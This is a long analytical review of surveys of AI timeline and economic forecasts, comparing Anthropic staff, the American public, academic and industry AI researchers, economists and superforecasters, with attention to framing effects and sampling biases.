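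Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of adults said AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of AI company staff said so for any task. If the share of adults who said AI would never make a Nobel-level discovery was near the top of that range, then about two in five expected one by 2030, about two in five ruled it out, and one in five expected it later. Averaging those answers into a single "public timeline" would be misleading, because it would describe a moderate position that few people hold.

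Staff also estimated AI's share of the work of building a frontier model. The median answers were 51% today, 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030. The 2030 figure is close to full automation of AI research, but the remaining 5% could still limit its speed. If AI's part of the work took no time and the human part set the pace, research at those three shares could go at most about 2, 5 and 20 times as fast as it would with no AI. An employee could therefore give the median answer for 2030 and still agree with critics of the runaway loop that the remaining human work will hold it back.

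### From five answers to a growth rate

The gap in implied growth has attracted a lot of attention, but it is the result furthest removed from what respondents said. Sacher and colleagues calculated a growth forecast for each person from their answers to five questions, using a model that Anthropic's economists had published a month earlier, so an employee could have an implied forecast of 17.1% without having thought about GDP.

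The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* illustrates with a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and might take over ordering supplies altogether. It also creates new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to see first. The model adds up such changes across all work in the American economy. The result depends on the five things the survey measured: what AI can do, how much people use it, how much it does alone, how much time it saves, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs.

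The final gap is so wide because these beliefs compound. Suppose an office uses AI for 40% of its working hours, and those tasks then take half as long. It can do the same work in 80% of the hours, so it can produce 25% more in the original hours. If the tasks take a quarter of the time instead, it can produce 43% more. If they take half the time but the office uses AI for 80% of its hours, the gain is 67%. Someone who holds both of the more optimistic beliefs would predict a gain of 150%, which is more than the 43% and 67% gains added together. Anthropic's model is more elaborate, but small differences of opinion compound in it in much the same way.

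The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. If sustained, that rate would double the economy in about 32 years, while the 17.1% implied by the median Anthropic employee's answers would double it in about four and a half. Growth reaches 15% a year in the "extreme" scenario, one of three that Anthropic's economists described for 2030, so at least half of the staff whose answers went into the model implied faster growth than that. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast. The economists Alex Imas and Ben Moll have dismissed double-digit growth in the next decade, Fortune (2026) reported.

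The public's figure of 5.4% also needs scrutiny, because it is about two and a half times the recent growth rate. The median American's answers imply an economy about 10% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. That is close to Anthropic's "substantial" scenario, in which AI matters more than the internet or the railways did. Around 10% of the public gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. Most Americans probably wouldn't predict a boom if asked about the economy directly. They may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply, or the model may turn modest beliefs into too much growth. The survey data don't distinguish between these explanations, but if the model is at fault, the staff figure is inflated too.

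The researchers could run the model only for people who had answered every question it needed. That left 1,093 staff and 3,259 adults, or roughly three-fifths of the adults they had asked about 2030. People willing to answer all of those questions have probably thought about AI more than most.

Beliefs about time saved contribute the most to the growth gap. On tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document, 85% of staff said AI cut the time at least in half. 59% said the task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. These are people's own estimates, which nobody checked against measured times. The two groups agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how much it already helps, as well as about the future.

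### The same link to unemployment

Most Anthropic staff expected American unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. The answers don't suggest that this gap comes from staff having a gloomier theory of what automation does to jobs.

Among both Anthropic employees and American workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the slopes of the two groups' lines as almost identical. If two Anthropic employees differ by 20 percentage points in how much of their own work they expect AI to do, their unemployment forecasts will differ, on average, by about as much as those of two American workers who are also 20 points apart. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups start from different beliefs about what AI will be able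 to do, but don't seem to hold different theories of the labour market.

That reading is reasonable, but finding the same slope in both groups doesn't prove that they reasoned the same way. Some people give dramatic answers to every question about AI and others give cautious ones, which would produce an upward slope in any group even if nobody had reasoned from their own job to the whole economy. The shared assumption is also disputed. Some reviewers of Anthropic's model questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, since cheaper work can create more demand for it. If they are right, the staff and the public are making the same mistake, and the staff's is bigger because they expect more automation.

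The staff's forecast resembles that of their chief executive. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the survey study, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no sign of AI-driven mass unemployment in the national data and didn't expect AI to raise the rate noticeably over the following year. Both can be right, because McCrory's forecast covers only one year and Amodei's runs to 2030. NDTV reports that 95% of the staff expected Anthropic itself to employ more people within a year.

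### People who use AI but don't build it

Americans who use AI regularly at work expect more of it than those who have never used it there, so the split does not follow employment at an AI company alone. Among Americans who had never used AI at work, 28% expected it to match professionals on at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of regular users at work and 96% of Anthropic staff.

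Regular use is therefore associated with 28 of the 68 points between non-users and staff. It may not cause all 28, because people who already expect a lot from AI have more reason to start using it. Even if it did, 40 points would remain. The gap is slightly larger, at 42 points, when staff are compared with Americans who work in computing, engineering and science. Those workers expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% for workers in general and 75% for Anthropic's staff. Regular users in those fields expected 40%, little more than half the staff figure. The staff sample also includes many people who aren't engineers, so having a technical job can't be the main reason the company differs.

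Staff use AI in a way that few other people can. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, citing a companion study, reports that by August the AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and that in research the ratio was 19 to one. A survey may count both an engineer who supervises a team of agents and an accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph as regular users. McCrory thinks Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, so its experience may foreshadow everyone else's. If he is right, ordinary workers should be reporting time savings like those of Anthropic's staff by early 2028.

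When Anthropic put its economic model online in September, 23,075 visitors from 146 countries answered a shorter version of the questions within 48 hours. Their answers implied growth of 12.5%, about three-fifths of the way from the public's figure to the staff's. These visitors chose to try an AI company's economic model, so they are not a representative sample. But very few of them can have worked at Anthropic, which had only a small fraction of that many employees. Evidently, many people who don't build AI models expect something close to what the builders expect.

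Anthropic's customers also seem to expect more from AI than American workers in general. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* describes a separate survey of about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, while only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of theirs by 2030. The two questions aren't equivalent, since someone who expects AI to do 60% of her job could say yes to the first and no to the second. But the Claude users were looking only a year ahead, and the American workers about four. Claude users with at least 15 years' experience in the job thought AI could currently do about 10 percentage points less of their work than those in their first year did.

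### What dates does the public give?

Many people have no definition of AGI in mind, which is a drawback of asking the public when it will arrive. The eight-task question avoids this problem, and its answers can serve as a rough substitute. An AI system that matched skilled professionals on seven tasks from a list of eight that ends with Nobel-level science would meet some definitions of AGI, though not those that require physical work. On that reading, more than half of Americans who regularly use AI at work expect something like AGI by 2030, as do more than a quarter of those who have never used it at work. Both groups have short timelines if they gave the dates they consider most likely.

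When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, the five-point rise is probably more than chance, although it could partly reflect who happened to answer. Implied economic growth barely changed, going from 5.4% to 5.6%. People seem to have become more optimistic about what AI might discover without expecting it to do much more for the economy, a combination Narayanan and Kapoor would consider sensible.

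The Nobel question is imprecise, and nobody will be able to check the answers against the official list in 2030, because committees often wait decades before awarding a prize. The answers also depend on how much human help is allowed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that an AI system working with people might contribute to a Nobel-worthy discovery within 12 months, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*. His forecast is for an earlier date than the polls used, but the event he described is easier to achieve. Both polls also asked about a prize that doesn't exist for mathematics, where AI had its most spectacular successes that autumn.

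### A company polling itself

Anthropic chose the questions, surveyed its own employees, built the model that produced the growth figures, and published the results while preparing to go public. According to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, its IPO filing implied a possible market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers. A finding that the people closest to the technology expect it to do most office work by 2030 supports that valuation.

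Truthdig argues that Anthropic can justify its value only if AI displaces a large part of the workforce. If so, the forecast of 12% unemployment would also be a sales pitch, even though companies don't usually advertise that their product will put people out of work. This is a reason to be careful with the results, but not to discard them. Sacher and colleagues say repeatedly that the staff's answers aren't company plans or official forecasts, and there is no sign that the employees misreported their views. Still, answering an employer's poll may encourage people to give the answers their colleagues would respect.

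The survey also covers only one company, so its figures are better evidence about Anthropic than about AI builders in general. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, would be well outside the majority at Anthropic, but the survey can't show whether he is unusual among his own colleagues.

### Experts are more hopeful, which is a different gap

In a survey published in 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same questions to about 5,000 members of the public and a group of AI experts, meaning people who research, build or work with the technology. Most of the questions were about whether AI would be good for people, so the answers are little help in judging how soon transformative AI will arrive.

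WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the following 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About twice as many of the public expected a negative effect as a positive one. More than three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while 24% of the public thought so and 43% expected it to harm them. Among the experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected a positive effect on the country, so a panel with more women would have been noticeably less hopeful.

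Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual collection of data about the field, breaks down the same divide by subject. Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* reports from the index that 84% of experts and 44% of American adults expected AI to be good for medical care, while 69% and 21% expected it to be good for the economy. These figures appear to be republished from Pew, so they shouldn't count as a second measurement of the gap. Neither group was hopeful about AI's effect on the news, elections or personal relationships.

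Pew's experts were much less likely than the public to believe that AI will replace a lot of workers, while Anthropic's staff expected considerably more unemployment than the public did. The questions differed, and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. But Pew's experts are also a much broader group than the employees of one frontier company, so it would be a mistake to use either group as a stand-in for the other.

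The experts and the public in Pew's survey also disagreed about which jobs were in danger. The experts were almost twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, while the public was more likely to expect fewer for teachers, musicians and doctors. Both groups put cashiers at the top of the list and had similar views about journalists, software engineers and therapists.

The public's pessimism about AI is more specific than a general dislike of technology. In the first wave of its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Nationally, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. Job loss was the most common fear in every state and was shared by 64% of people nationally, while 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for their thinking. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and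 society, discussed similar fears in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, along with the worry that people can't control AI at all. People with these fears must think AI will be fairly powerful. Many people who tell pollsters they dislike AI may expect transformative AI sooner than some of the economists who are relaxed about it.

The Claude users who handed over more of their work to AI expected it to take on a larger share of that work, and they were also more optimistic about their own pay and job security. But across the United States, opposition to AI has grown at almost the same time as chatbot use, which has more than doubled since 2023 to half of adults, according to El País' *A pesar de lo que parece, entre las promesas de la IA*. Young people are especially likely to expect more harm than good. People who choose to delegate their work to AI may have been optimistic before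 they started.

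## Do researchers at AI companies expect it sooner than other AI researchers?

Anthropic's staff differ from the American public in many ways besides their employer, so university AI researchers are a better comparison group. In the closest study of the two groups, researchers at frontier companies were more confident than academics that AI will be able to automate AI research. Surveys that compare universities with industry as a whole have found almost no difference. Both results can be right, because most researchers in industry don't work at frontier companies.

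### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews about the automation of AI research, and 25 accepted, including seven from frontier companies and nine academics. In August and September 2025, the team interviewed each of them for 40 to 60 minutes. They asked how AI would speed up research, what might get in the way, and whether to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI self-improvement speeds up until it no longer needs people.

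Most participants (17) expected AI to become very good at programming, then to take on parts of research projects, and eventually to run whole ones. Participants disagreed about whether there were major obstacles to this. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements. The academics' views varied more, and several expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. The four former company researchers were divided, while the few participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly saw major obstacles.

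Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished the taste needed to choose experiments from the skill needed to run them, and both optimists and sceptics often thought taste would be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that it is very hard to judge a model's ideas because nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field. The student added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but models tend to learn what is typical. Two other participants thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to throw out the bad ones. Eleven mentioned computing power, which some saw as an engineering problem and others as a possible physical limit on explosive growth.

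Where someone worked didn't reliably predict these answers. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, because much of it is searching through the many settings that affect how a model trains. One researcher at a frontier company expected self-improvement to come gradually, rather than suddenly start working one day. The PhD student who doubted that AI could have groundbreaking ideas still expected it to find much more efficient ways of pre-training models within a year or two.

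The list of interview questions didn't include one about the year, so nobody can convert "clear path" into a date. One company researcher did volunteer a calculation, which started from AI's ability at the time to complete software tasks of roughly one to two hours about half the time. The researcher assumed that this task length would double every four months. Five more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a full working week, in the spring of 2027. A system could pass that single milestone and still fall well short of AGI.

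Those who disagreed about the obstacles did not always disagree about the risk. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. A larger group, mostly academics, accepted that it could happen but weren't very worried.

The two groups had seven and nine people, so one or two unusual participants could change the comparison, and the team didn't choose participants at random. Of the 25 participants, seven came from a search for papers on subjects such as automated research and the intelligence explosion, and eight from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through participants' recommendations and contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. An academic who works on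 self-improving models probably takes the idea more seriously than the average professor, so the sample may understate the gap. Company researchers with friends in AI safety may also take it more seriously than their colleagues, which would overstate the gap. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Severin Field, the lead author, sorted the participants' remarks into themes, and no second person checked the sorting. The team used Claude, a model made by one of the companies whose staff they were studying, to place people in categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". The choice of categories can affect the results considerably. Field and colleagues report in one place that 17 of 25 participants expected companies increasingly to keep their best research systems for internal use, and in another that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did, while six gave a mixed one.

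### How each side explains the other

The participants had theories about why the other group saw things differently. A former company researcher attributed the difference mostly to experience, because people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier and which objections from those years turned out to be false. A current company researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of what was happening than many politicians. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss these scenarios at work because leadership encourages it, while academics worry that the subject will cost them funding.

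The academics partly agreed with this description of themselves. A professor said that people at universities assume you don't know enough if you aren't critical. A PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. Field and colleagues trace this caution to decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and to peer review, which rewards people for finding faults. The sceptics explained the companies' confidence by saying that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers mentioned that deep believers often leave universities to join frontier companies.

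These theories are about why people hold their views, so they are little help in deciding who is right. They suggest that the two groups' stated views may differ more than their actual views. If talking about an intelligence explosion harms a professor's reputation and helps a company researcher's, both have a reason to adjust their answers, in opposite directions. The interviews were anonymous, which should have weakened that incentive.

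### China and Europe

A professor at a Chinese university told the interviewers that users of the social network Weibo considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies focused on applications that make money. The professor didn't share this scepticism, and expected companies to remove humans from AI research once humans became the bottleneck. Several participants reported similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, and one contrasted it with Silicon Valley's mindset. If these impressions are accurate, building large models isn't enough to make people expect an explosion, since Chinese companies build them too. But these are the impressions of a handful of people, and Field and colleagues call any conclusion about other countries speculative.

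The surveys by Grace and colleagues are a reason to doubt that early dates are mainly a Californian belief. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier finding, since someone with a degree from Beijing may work in California, and a person can expect HLMI early without expecting AI to improve itself explosively.

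### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues' surveys are the best-known source of actual dates from AI researchers, but the dates depend heavily on how the team asked.

In the latest survey, from October 2023, the team randomly assigned half the respondents to give the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with settled views should give the same timeline either way, but the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34. Because the groups were assigned at random, they held much the same views on average, so the difference must be almost entirely a framing effect, caused by the wording of the question. One possible reason is that a list running from 10 to 50 years makes 50 years seem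 like a normal time to wait.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, when the survey set the probabilities | 17 |
| HLMI, when the survey set the periods | 34 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 |
| Human-level AI in their own research area, projected from past progress | 19 (median projection) |
| Full automation of labour | 93 |

The 17-year difference between the two versions is about as large as the 18-year gap AI Impacts found between people working on AGI and other AI researchers. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a difference in dates between a poll of company staff and a poll of professors to the respondents' employers, unless both polls asked the same question in the same way.

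The question about full automation had an even larger effect, which persisted across surveys. Its 50% date was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023, while the dates for HLMI were 2061, 2060 and 2047. Grace and colleagues don't know why the two are so far apart, but different questions led up to them. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers one at a time, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who gave dates for HLMI had first considered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. People may well give later dates after imagining a machine replacing a surgeon than after imagining one folding a shirt. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that no major disruption would hold up science.

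Respondents in 2023 expected AI researchers to be harder to automate than any of the 39 narrower tasks in the survey. Two years later, most of the frontier company researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues described a clear path to automating AI research. AI's improvement in between probably explains some of the difference. The survey's strict standard for automating a job must also explain some of it, since AI can speed up research enormously before it meets that standard.

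Grace and colleagues also asked the same respondents about an argument for a runaway loop, in which AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. A person could hold both views, though there is some tension between them.

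Many of the respondents may have been forming their views as they answered, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. One of the PhD students Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that most AI researchers think about an intelligence explosion at all. In *My hobby*, the researcher Leo Gao, writing as nablatheta, describes stopping 38 people in the conference hall at NeurIPS 2024, the largest gathering of AI researchers, to ask what "AGI" stood for. Of those 38, 63% could answer.

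The sample is so small that the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower, and a person can know the idea without knowing the English abbreviation. But if many AI researchers had barely come across the term, that would help explain why a small change of wording moved the date by 17 years.

About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size, and the team found no sign of a response bias large enough to change the results much. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

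A bigger problem is that the survey is old. The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. There is little reason to think it is still 2047. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable theorems, but AI was proving famous conjectures by 2026. Sarma and colleagues still relied on the 2023 results in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasts.

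### Opinions without dates

Sceptics often quote a figure from a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure doesn't show when they expect AGI, since a person can doubt scaling without having a long timeline, as Chollet's case shows.

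The AAAI figure doesn't show whether company researchers differ from academics either. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked at companies. The overall percentage would be the same if the two groups had answered identically or if every company respondent had been among the 24% who didn't doubt scaling, in which case about 94% of everyone else would have doubted it.

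*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, reports answers from 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online. The team published the results in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, less than a year after the survey by Grace and colleagues. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team deliberately left AGI undefined. Someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both have agreed, and surveys generally find that people lean towards agreeing with a statement put to them.

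Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Of this group, 5% named existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Only 2% named hype as their main worry, compared with 10% of those who disagreed.

About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. O'Donovan and colleagues compared these groups' worries, but not their answers about AGI. Hype was the main worry for 7% of researchers in firms and 4% of those in universities. Researchers in firms were also more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. If they believed more strongly in AGI, you would expect fewer of them to worry about hype, but they may also see more of it, in sales meetings and in their own companies' announcements.

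Sociologists of technology have argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed, because they know how messy the work is. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this. The survey does show that researchers hold a wide range of opinions, but most respondents worked in universities, some distance from the largest models. In the interviews, the people closest to those models saw a clear path more often than the others did.

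The team also criticizes Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if expertise in AI gave them special insight into the future, and for hiding their uncertainty behind probabilities. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the dates. But leaving dates out of the question doesn't solve this problem, because finding out whether builders expect AGI sooner than other researchers requires asking both groups when they expect it.

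### Industry as a whole

Two studies have asked researchers in industry and in universities the same questions, so wording can't explain any difference between the two groups' answers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

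| Statement | Academics | Industry | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |

People in industry gave nearly the same answers as academics, and were if anything slightly more doubtful that existing methods are enough. The safety researchers' answers were very different from both groups'. The published percentages and averages suggest that the sample included only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers, so the small differences between industry and academia aren't meaningful. The safety researchers' different answers are unsurprising, because most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which people join because they already think advanced AI is worth worrying about.

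The second study is much stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, assembled a panel of 339 prominent experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and senior technical staff from frontier companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of questions, which began in the summer of 2025. The questions covered specific outcomes, such as how well AI would do on a difficult mathematics test and how many working hours it would assist with. The researchers then compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals in pairs.

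Of 408 such comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the study's threshold. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups expect similar futures, and they question the common belief that employees of AI companies are more optimistic about fast progress. Narayanan, the best-known advocate of slow diffusion, is a co-author of the study, but so are Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, and more than a dozen others.

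This appears to contradict the Anthropic poll, partly because the panel compares experts with other experts, and experts of all kinds expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The panel's industry group also mixes frontier company staff with people from the rest of the private sector. If a fifth of that group expected far faster progress than everyone else, the group's median would move only modestly, and a statistical test on so small a group could easily miss the shift. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between parts of the panel have less power to detect differences.

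The interviews fit this explanation, since participants from the rest of industry mostly saw major obstacles, as many academics did. The panel's forecasts fit it too. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid-progress scenario for 2030, which is closest to what some of the companies' leaders predict, and a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI barely improves. On this evidence, having a research job in industry makes little difference to what someone expects. Working at a frontier company may make a large difference, but only small or indirect studies have looked for one.

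The panel has since forecast when AGI will arrive, in a round held in April and May and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The report defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050. With the 20% chance that it doesn't included, the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived is closer to 2057.

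The panel's date for AGI is later than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023 for HLMI, even though HLMI is a harder target because it includes physical work. This doesn't mean that experts have become more sceptical, because the panel includes economists and policy specialists, and they were forecasting when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it. In the same round, the experts raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

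### A gap older than the companies

Polls taken before most of the frontier companies existed point to the same kind of gap that AI Impacts found in published predictions. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the field's 50th anniversary, attendees voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. At a 2009 conference devoted to AGI, 21 people gave 2040 as the date by which a machine would have an even chance of passing the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. At the 2011 conference in the same series, nearly half of the 60 survey respondents expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*.

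Those polls asked different questions, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gap. Müller and Bostrom (2016) made a better comparison in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by sending the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They used the older definition of HLMI, which is easier to meet because it covers only most professions. The table gives each group's median answers.

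| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI enthusiasts' 50% date was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The gap among published predictions was larger, at 18 years, probably because people who publish a date have stronger views than people who answer a survey. The two groups' 10% dates were almost identical, so the most-cited authors thought early success about as likely as the enthusiasts did.

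People usually quote Müller and Bostrom's overall median, 2040, as the view of AI experts. It is the same as the AGI group's median, unsurprisingly, since that group supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI conferences, so attendees knew who was asking and were more than twice as likely to reply as the most-cited authors were. Combining groups in this way can make the views of the whole field look closer to those of its most enthusiastic members.

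The groups disagreed more sharply about what would follow human-level AI. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level, compared with 50% among the most-cited authors. On average, the AGI group also saw a higher chance of both an extremely good outcome for humanity (28% versus 20% among the most-cited authors) and an existential catastrophe (24% versus 8%).

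## Where do professional forecasters and economists stand?

Economists and superforecasters have relevant expertise but don't build AI models, so their answers help test whether outsiders are sceptical. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, both groups thought considerable AI progress by 2030 was more likely than not, but they were much more sceptical about its economic effects.

### Three scenarios for 2030

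Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from companies that develop or apply frontier models and 25 policy specialists, mostly from American think tanks.

All respondents read three descriptions of what AI might do as cheaply and reliably as a person by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced human a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. Respondents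 then estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for reality.

| Group | Moderate or rapid (average probability) | Rapid (median probability) | US growth if rapid, 2025–29 | US growth if rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 15% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 10% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
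| Public | 59% | 19% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists on average gave 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one. Superforecasters were the most cautious group, giving 45% to slow progress and just under 13% to rapid progress. The public gave 41% each to slow and moderate progress and 18% to rapid progress.

Forecasts differed much more within each group than between groups. The middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%, and the middle half of the economists had almost exactly the same range. Sarma and colleagues describe the same kind of disagreement inside organisations, where people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

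However, the study can't separate out the views of people who build the models, because its 27 industry respondents included people from well-funded start-ups that only apply other companies' models, and the main results combine the industry respondents with the think-tank staff. The survey is also getting old. In its slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult research problems, which was no longer true in mathematics by autumn 2026.

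### Capable machines and ordinary growth

Taking all the scenarios into account, economists, AI experts and superforecasters each had a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth for 2025–29. The public's median was 2.4%, about the same as the average for the previous five years. The economists' median was a little higher than most official and private forecasts, which were around 2%.

Even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by the late 2040s, less than the roughly 4% a year at which the United States grew between 1951 and 1973. Still, an economy growing at 3.5% doubles in about 20 years instead of 28, and Karger and colleagues calculate that by 2050 it would be 25% larger than under the economists' main forecast. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in this scenario, with AI responsible for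 roughly half of the fall.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives slow diffusion as the economists' main reason for not forecasting faster growth, a point Narayanan and Kapoor also stress. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. People whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, since it isn't clear whether it would include an economy in space.

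The AI experts expected more growth than the economists but were gloomier about who would benefit. Under the rapid scenario, they forecast 8% unemployment in 2050, against the economists' 6%, and a median household income of $95,000, against $100,000. They expected workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 40% in 2050, while the economists expected it to fall to 45%.

These growth forecasts are far below the 17.1% that Anthropic derived with a model from its staff's answers. The method may explain part of the gap. In Karger and colleagues' survey, people typed in a growth rate on a page that prominently displayed past growth, and the researchers suspect that this pulled some answers towards the historical average. The method may also matter for the public's forecasts, since ordinary Americans predicted growth of 2.4% when asked directly, but their answers to Anthropic's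 questions about AI implied 5.4%. The comparison is rough because the samples and dates differ, but it suggests that many people don't connect their beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the economy.

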